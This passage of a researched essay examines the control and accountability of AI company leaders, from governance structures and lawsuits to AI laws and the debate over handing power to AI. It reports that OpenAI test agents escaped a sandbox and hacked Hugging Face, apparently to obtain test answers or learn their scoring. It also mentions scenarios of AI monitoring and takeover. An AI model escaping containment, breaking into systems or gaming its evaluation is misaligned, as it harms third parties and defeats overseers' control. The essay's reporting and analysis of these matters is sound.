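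He was also vague about building the next AI, the task that matters most for control. He wrote that "we may want limits" on this, and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say how much autonomy would be too much. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic had told investors that each version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next. It had also said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, and each of those contributions is a task by his definition.

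Outsiders disagree about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely and often criticises it, thinks the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

Mowshowitz has the stronger case about Amodei's stated wishes, because no quotation in the dispute shows him wanting an AI to govern. Williams is more convincing about where Amodei's forecasts lead. If AI eventually does everything, as Amodei expects, and ordinary people lose their economic leverage, good intentions won't be enough to keep them in charge. Amodei also had reasons to deny the report whether or not it was true. His company had sold shares to the public six days earlier, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handover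 is feeding a backlash.

### Wang, Altman and "The Silent Consensus"

Anthropic's competitors had been rejecting handover for some weeks by then, without naming the company. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Altman said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". At a *New York Times* conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used.

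Amodei accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human agency while building the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. The criticism is partly fair, since OpenAI and Meta are also trying to build superintelligence and automate work. A leader who opposes handing control to AI should be able to name something his company won't build or won't let its AI decide. Altman has at least proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, though the companies would set them.

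Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former adviser in the Trump White House, made the fullest argument against handover of anyone at the company. He first gave it as a lecture at Harvard in October, then published a version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own. He had explained in August, in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), that his team's task is to ask how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency.

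The "silent consensus" is the belief that AI will surpass human intelligence, become better suited than people to run companies and governments, and therefore end up running them. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry accepts this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because everyone thinks it is good. He told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and that some people there welcome it.

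Ball says, "I despise the silent consensus." He argues that its believers have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. If someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about speed, but it is weaker against the claim that displacement will come eventually, because companies and governments often take years to reorganise around a new technology. Ball concedes that he may be wrong. He says that if companies run entirely by AI start to beat those run by people, society may have to abandon "many foundational tenets of liberalism".

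He hopes instead that people will use AI to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". Hawley might not find the difference reassuring.

Ball's account helps explain why the charge and the denials can both seem true. Most people in an industry can dislike the idea of machine rule and still build towards it if each thinks that nobody can prevent it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that it is easy to oppose handing control to AI in principle, but that organisations end up bringing it about faster whatever their original goal. Mowshowitz thinks that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, and that the companies have no better one. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, is more hopeful. He wants to keep people in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor and restrain the rest, though Mowshowitz notes that this would need a cap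 on the pace of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

Zhou, a writer who had mostly stayed out of arguments about AI, objects to handover even if it works. He thinks every person and every society is a coalition of competing wills, so no ruler could satisfy them all, and a permanent settlement would create permanent losers. "I do not consent," he wrote. He shares the populists' anger at "power-seeking men who think they know what's best for us", but his reasoning is pluralist in Mudde's terms, because it implies that the people have no single will.

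### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The frankest documents about who should control AI are almost a decade old. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk left in 2018 and later started xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission for profit, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public.

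Fear of Google recurs in the early emails. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The following year Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind, which Google owned, would be very bad news because of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Both men were describing what they thought a competitor would do, so neither email shows that Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, wanted to rule the world.

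By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, and they negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as others joined. On 20 September Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman that the proposed structure would give Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). Musk had said he didn't want to end up controlling it, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much control meant to him.

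Sutskever then wrote that he and his colleagues shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same email he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

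These emails deserve more weight than the slide. Their senders and dates are known, and the senders were arguing in private, years before any lawsuit. But they were bargaining over shares and titles, which gave each side a reason to suspect the other. Musk's lawyers later chose emails that suggested a broken promise, and OpenAI published others to show that Musk had wanted control himself.

Other exhibits concern more ordinary ambitions. In private notes from 2017, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. That is evidence that he wanted a fortune, but not that he also wanted godlike power.

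The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the verdict did not settle who had wanted to control AGI.

### Who wants what

| | Predicts that machines will hold power | Wants them to | Wants power himself | Fears a rival will get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, in research and much of the economy | For some tasks; he rejects it for government | No direct evidence | Yes, above all China |
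| Altman | Warns that it could happen | No | Cofounders questioned his motives in 2017 | Yes, Google in 2015 |
| Musk | Yes | Seems to have accepted it | Asked for initial control of OpenAI; cofounders feared it would be absolute | Yes, DeepMind |
| Some Anthropic employees | Yes, by anonymous accounts | Yes, in many cases | No direct evidence | Some founders feared OpenAI |

Musk has come closer than any other AI chief executive to welcoming machine rule, though Axios treated him only in passing. He has long predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". Teslo recalls that Musk first took an interest in AI to oppose Larry Page, the Google cofounder, who was at ease with machines succeeding humanity. Yet Musk has since written that if superintelligence reached the stars, humanity would have met "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader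 is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. Musk posts a great deal, often flippantly, and has also backed implants to help people keep up with machines, so the remark may reflect a mood more than a plan, but Amodei has said nothing that goes as far.

Musk is also the only one of these leaders who asked, in his own words, for control of a company that he thought might build AGI. He expected to dilute that control, and wanting to run a company doesn't mean he wanted to rule the world. The emails show that two colleagues couldn't work out what Altman wanted, but not that he wanted to rule. The lack of such evidence about Amodei is only slightly reassuring, since few people would write down an ambition to rule, and no lawsuit has exposed his early emails the way Musk's lawsuit exposed OpenAI's.

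Fear of a rival is the best-supported motive. It was one reason people founded OpenAI and then Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's founders had worried while at OpenAI that it would monopolise AI, according to Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm. The fear may well be sincere each time, but it has led to another company trying to build advanced AI, run by another person whom the other leaders don't trust.

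That is why Sutskever's objection to Musk is more useful than any guess about Musk's character. Sutskever and Brockman objected to a structure that would have let Musk become a dictator, without claiming to know that he would. The same objection applies to any AI company whose leader no one else can overrule.

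## Who can hold AI company leaders to account?

It is fairly easy to check which AI companies have a leader whom nobody can overrule, because publicly traded companies must disclose who elects their directors. Courts, regulators and outside inspectors may also be able to hold a leader to account. Under Bovens's definition, any of these must be able to demand information, judge what they learn and impose consequences. It also matters whether they could still do so if the company stopped cooperating.

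### The dismissal that lasted four days

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who removed him left the board.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. The company's parent was a nonprofit, so its directors did not answer to investors. But almost all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the directors with little to govern. Forethought treats subordinates' refusal to cooperate as a protection against a bad ruler, though at OpenAI the threat of it protected Altman from the board.

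The episode provides less evidence about disputes over safety. An independent review found that the directors dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than fear of a dangerous model. Nobody knows whether the staff would have rebelled if the board had dismissed him to stop such a model.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company but can appoint and remove all its directors. OpenAI agreed to this power in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so the company can't quietly drop it. The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

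The company's directors can therefore fire Altman, and the foundation can replace directors who refuse to act. But many of the same people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some precautions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

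The committee also has to choose to intervene. Normally an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Anyone who took up Altman's offer to hold him accountable would have to persuade the committee or the directors. Aprill says outsiders have difficulty knowing how well they govern, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about it.

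### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and the Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven cofounders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share offering, describes this arrangement.

The trust elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. The Founder LLC owns one share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those three seats, and Daniela chairs the board.

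If the trust's four directors agreed, they could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive a special class of shares that carry votes only on certain matters. As at OpenAI in 2023, the staff could decide a fight between the chief executive and his supervisors, though at Anthropic they would do it by voting under rules that everyone knew beforehand.

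Ordinary investors have almost no say in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders' share keeps its 50.1 per cent however many shares Anthropic sells. A founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still help decide how the LLC votes, so the founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth would not reduce their control.

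But Amodei shares this control with the other founders. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the vote, and if they can't agree, the vote is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz thinks the trust would run Anthropic after that.

The trustees are the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz sees them as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees. *Anthropic's corporate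 structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trust's governing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see how someone might dissolve the trust.

The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, and they influence Claude mainly by choosing directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that reserves for the board the decision to release a dangerous model.

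Empty board seats can also weaken the arrangement. In early October, before the share offering, loops counted only six directors, three of them chosen by the trust, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the right to break ties. If the board had split evenly over something he had done, he would have had the deciding vote.

### Two founders whom nobody can outvote

Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. He owns most of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. At Meta's annual meeting in May, Class B made up 16 per cent of the shares represented but about 66 per cent of the votes (Meta, 2026).

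Some shareholders want Meta to move to one vote per share within about seven years. According to Boardroom Alpha's summary, management replies that the present structure lets the company plan for the long term and that independent directors already provide oversight. Those directors can question Zuckerberg, but he has enough votes to replace them and to defeat the proposal.

Elon Musk has gone further at SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would be able to control the election of the entire board. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of the Class B shares. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85 per cent before the company went public. A founder with special shares can usually defeat a board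 that turns against him, but the board keeps the formal power to try to remove him. SpaceX's directors appear to lack that power, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

Before SpaceX's initial public offering, three public pension officials, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, complained in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* that nobody could dismiss Musk without his own vote. They expected him to keep about 79 per cent of the votes with 42 per cent of the equity.

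SpaceX also makes it hard for shareholders to put proposals to a meeting. For most kinds of proposal, they must have held at least 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months and must canvass holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a 3 per cent stake would cost about $30 billion. Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions in disputes with the company. Musk now has something close to the "unilateral absolute control" over SpaceX that Sutskever feared he would get at OpenAI.

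Google's Sundar Pichai is in a more ordinary position. He is an employee, and the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have enough votes to replace the board that employs him.

Share structures protect leaders only from their own investors, so Zuckerberg's votes couldn't protect Meta from claims by people outside the company. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same issue, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan.

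### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

The most important test of outside accountability so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. Its agents got out of a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

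About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, though no one at OpenAI had told them to attack anybody. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR investigated separately and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score them (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

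California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety. In the complaint, he says that OpenAI told investors about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. An executive would be unlikely to give figures like these in a television interview.

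An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Bonta was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps may count in its favour, but if other laboratories have the same problem, that is a weak defence and a reason to investigate them too. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

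Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of the 700 agents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $3.5 million, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. The order might matter more than the money, because it could control how OpenAI tests its next models.

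California is suing both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to supervise the company.

Florida's suit names Altman, unlike California's. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June complaint with ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and possible penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General accuses Altman and the company of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety despite repeated warnings from experts. Boone counts at least eight states that were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. If Florida wins, the court will hold Altman to account for OpenAI's conduct regardless of his offer to Carlson.

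These suits also partly address the complaint that nobody elected AI leaders, because California voters elect the state's attorney general, who can take OpenAI to court.

### What the new AI laws require

California is relying on its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which long predate frontier AI. Several governments have also passed laws aimed at the companies that build it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the rules in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes those in Illinois.

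| Law | When it applies | What the largest developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, and pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |
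| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Test their most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the states fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York can charge up to $3 million for later ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour.

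The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. The European Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. It has had these powers only since August, so nobody knows how willing it will be to use them on the largest American companies.

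The small American fines would still have some effect, because a company that breaks the law invites lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from investors, all of which can cost more than $1 million. But a chief executive who thought an extra month's lead over a rival was worth billions would not give it up to avoid the fine.

A more basic weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes its own safety framework. California can punish a developer for breaking its promises or lying about them, but a developer that promises little can comply easily. The law also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control is reportable if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It isn't obvious that the attack on Hugging Face fits either description, which may help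 explain why older laws are so important in Bonta's case.

The audits in Illinois could fix part of this, because someone outside the company would check whether it follows its own framework. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

Congress has passed no comparable law, and the Sanders-Casar ban remains a bill. Congress could even override the state laws. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Congress to oppose a provision that would have overridden state rules on AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

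### Promises and invited inspectors

The nearest thing to a federal rule is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

A voluntary promise can still have legal force. Bonta's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, and a company that announced an audit and never carried it out could face the same accusation. But this also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

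Anthropic and OpenAI have separately let outside evaluators work inside the company. The terms differ somewhat:

- **Anthropic** has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).
- **OpenAI** has agreements with METR and with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave and work internally. Each has an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026).

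This is a large improvement on published promises. An evaluator who can read internal messages might learn that managers had ignored staff warnings about a danger. Some redactions are reasonable, since a full report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals. But a company under pressure will be tempted to call embarrassing facts confidential. Readers could better judge whether this had happened if evaluators always said how much information the company had removed, and what kind.

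Evaluators can't order a company to stop, and the company can decline to renew their access. Sacks already doubts that METR is independent of Anthropic. If evaluators need an invitation from the people they inspect, his doubt is hard to dispel even if every report is honest. A law guaranteeing their access, as Amodei proposes, would help.

### Grades for safety and transparency

Researchers can also judge companies without an invitation from them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the assembly where Sanders and Bannon spoke, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. They relied on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored better than a D for its plans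 to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence.

The grades are useful for comparing companies, but they depend on the panel's judgment, and the institute campaigns for tight limits on AI. A company may also score well by publishing a good plan that it later ignores. OpenAI tied for the highest grade seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, such as whether they reveal where their training data came from and how much computing power they used. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed some of the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI scored 14.

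The score shows how much outsiders can find out about a company without a subpoena, which for most companies is less than half of what the researchers looked for. It is weak evidence about safety, because a company could be open about a dangerous system, and IBM doesn't train the world's most capable models. Neither index carries penalties, though an investor or a legislator might act on a bad grade.

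### Employees who speak up

Outsiders often learn of a problem only because an employee tells them. OpenAI used to make speaking out risky. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that departing staff could lose stock they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, the federal government or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how they are handling the report.

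SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team might have to rely on California's general law for people who report illegal conduct. It also doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and took his warning to the public, was acting outside the channels that SB 53 protects.

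Employees have a different kind of power when many act together, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. Forethought warns that both kinds will weaken if AI takes over more of the work at these companies.

### Who pays to influence the judges

Voters and legislators could change all these rules, so companies spend money to influence them. Leading the Future, a political group that supports light federal rules for AI, raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump.

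On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies also lobby the federal government directly. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on this lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

This spending supports the populist complaint better than most of the evidence about the leaders' motives. When an industry spends heavily to defeat a legislator who wrote a law that would restrain it, other legislators will notice, even if he wins. Disagreement among the companies offers some protection, because a candidate who loses one company's support may gain another's. But then candidates on both sides are indebted to an AI company, and a candidate who distrusts all the companies has no comparable donor.

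### Which checks bind

The table applies Bovens's test to each forum and adds whether it could act against the company's wishes.

| Forum | Can it demand information? | Can it judge conduct? | What can it impose? | Can it act without the company's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's foundation | Yes | Yes | New directors, or a halt to a release | Yes, but it shares many directors with the company |
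| Anthropic's trust | Mostly through the directors it picks | Yes | Removal of four of seven directors | Yes, unless founders and employees overrule it |
| Boards of Meta and SpaceX | Yes | Yes | Little that the founder opposes | No, in practice |
| State attorneys general and courts | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | Penalties, loss of profits, orders to change | Yes |
| State AI laws | Yes, in set reports | Yes, through the state and its courts | Mostly small fines | Yes |
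| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Large fines, withdrawal of a model | Yes, within the EU |
| White House accord | Through promised audits | Yes, through auditors | Nothing certain | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Within agreed limits | Yes | Bad publicity | No |
| Safety and transparency indexes | They can only ask | Yes | Bad publicity | Yes, but from public information |

The claim that no one can stop AI leaders is false as a general statement. Courts can punish any of their companies, and most of the companies' boards could dismiss the chief executive. The claim is closest to true for Musk and Zuckerberg inside their own firms.

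But the binding American checks mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a judgment could take years. In the United States, no one outside a company has to approve its decision to train the next model. The people best placed to stop a dangerous model beforehand are OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's directors and the evaluators inside both companies. The evaluators can only warn, and the committee and directors have yet to show that they would overrule a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

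## Is AI concentrating power, and in companies or governments?

Weak checks on AI leaders matter more if those leaders have a lot of power to misuse. Hawley and Bannon expect most of that power to come from superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Other critics, mostly on the left, think the companies already have that power and that superintelligence is largely a distraction.

### Oligarchy without a godlike machine

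The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology firms, makes this case in *Artificial Power* (2025), starting with what the companies own. Around 2012, researchers found that existing AI methods worked much better with far more data and computing power. Google, Microsoft and Meta already had the data, the computers and the money, so they could outspend rivals or buy them. Newcomers have to rent computing power from big technology companies and often take their investment too, as OpenAI has from Microsoft and Anthropic has from Amazon and Google.

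Newcomers also need a way to reach customers. After a judge ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, the Justice Department asked him in 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser. OpenAI offered to buy it. AI Now took the offer as a sign that even the best-known start-up depended on a tech giant's distribution to reach the public. The judge later let Google keep Chrome.

On this view, AI also gives power to whoever uses it on other people. An employer can use it to set the pace of work, a shop to charge each customer a different price, and an immigration agency to choose whom to investigate. The people affected often don't know about the software and can't contest its decisions. AI Now says people mostly have AI "used on us, not by us". This is a good reply to Altman's forecast that AI will make everyone more capable. A job applicant can write a better letter with ChatGPT,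 but the employer may still use AI to decide who gets an interview.

None of this requires superintelligence. Banks and courts were using much simpler software in similar ways years ago, and AI Now thinks its argument holds "whether or not the technology even works well". It sees talk of artificial general intelligence as a way to silence critics, because the promise that a machine will soon cure cancer makes objections to a data centre look petty, and the chance that China might build it first makes regulation look reckless.

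Talk of godlike AI also raises money. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that SpaceX's pitch to investors in June depended heavily on the claim that such AI was close. The share sale briefly made Musk the world's first trillionaire. He could spend that wealth on politics straight away, even if the AI never arrived.

Maréchal argues that many technology billionaires sincerely believe in superintelligence, and aren't only using it as a sales pitch. She argues that they want it because it would let them do without other people. She calls this a "coup from above", a phrase borrowed from the surveillance scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Her evidence about how Musk already uses his wealth, for example to try to influence elections, is stronger than her evidence about what billionaires as a group want.

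Later events have weakened parts of AI Now's report, which said that AI had no profitable uses, or even any on the horizon, and called the industry a bubble. Anthropic's sales since then suggest that customers find its product useful, though revenue isn't profit. This doesn't weaken the report's central argument, because owning a technology gives a company more power if the technology works.

### What the figures measure

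People who say AI is concentrating power may mean control of the best models, ownership of computers, wealth, or the weakness of workers. These have not all moved in the same direction.

**The number of leading companies** measures how many can do things that others can't. AI Now counted six main American AI companies in 2025: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. By late 2026 three of them were ahead, though Amodei estimates that the leaders are usually only months apart. The group is very small, but no member has exclusive access to the best AI for long. The count somewhat overstates competition, since Google owns one of the three and has invested in another.

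**The lag of open-weight models** measures how easily people can stop relying on companies that keep their models closed. A company can't cut off or secretly change a model that someone runs on their own machines. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, and the gap is still a matter of months. But most people can't afford the computers to run a very large model, and a developer that releases one model can keep the next one closed. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Americans who switch to them may come to depend on Chinese companies instead of American ones.

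**Ownership of computing power** shows who can build and run AI on a large scale. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published data on 500 AI supercomputers. Companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities shrank. The data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a change this large is still the clearest evidence that companies have gained on governments.

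Governments also remain powerful. In the same data, about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Private companies own most of the machines, but those two governments can tax, regulate or seize nearly all of them.

A company's valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. After its first day on the stock market in November 2026, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about 28 times as much, according to the Associated Press. A higher valuation helps Anthropic raise money for data centres, acquisitions and lobbying, but it gives the company no authority over anyone, and much of the value could be lost in a crash. The rise also suggests that newer companies can succeed against the established giants, although Amazon and Google gained from it as investors.

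Personal wealth is easier to turn into political power than company money, because its owner doesn't have to persuade a board. According to Maréchal, Musk had more than $900 billion by mid-September 2026, about $200 billion more than in January.

**Labour's share of income** measures workers' bargaining power. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that American workers received just under 54 per cent of what businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the twentieth century. But most of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and economists have blamed imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few dominant firms, among other causes. If AI were now responsible, the share should be falling faster in industries that use AI heavily than in others.

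Wealth and computing power are becoming more concentrated, and workers' economic position was weakening before AI could have had much effect on it. Several companies can still build the best models. These figures don't measure whether a company can defy a government or be forced to obey one. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is better evidence on that question.

### Two restrictions on Claude

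Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use Claude for work that it forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while those restrictions were in place.

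In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department.

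Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work. He might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in public the day before the deadline. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as indispensable. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he gave a reason for each restriction:

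- **Surveillance.** The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and Amodei thought the law hadn't caught up.
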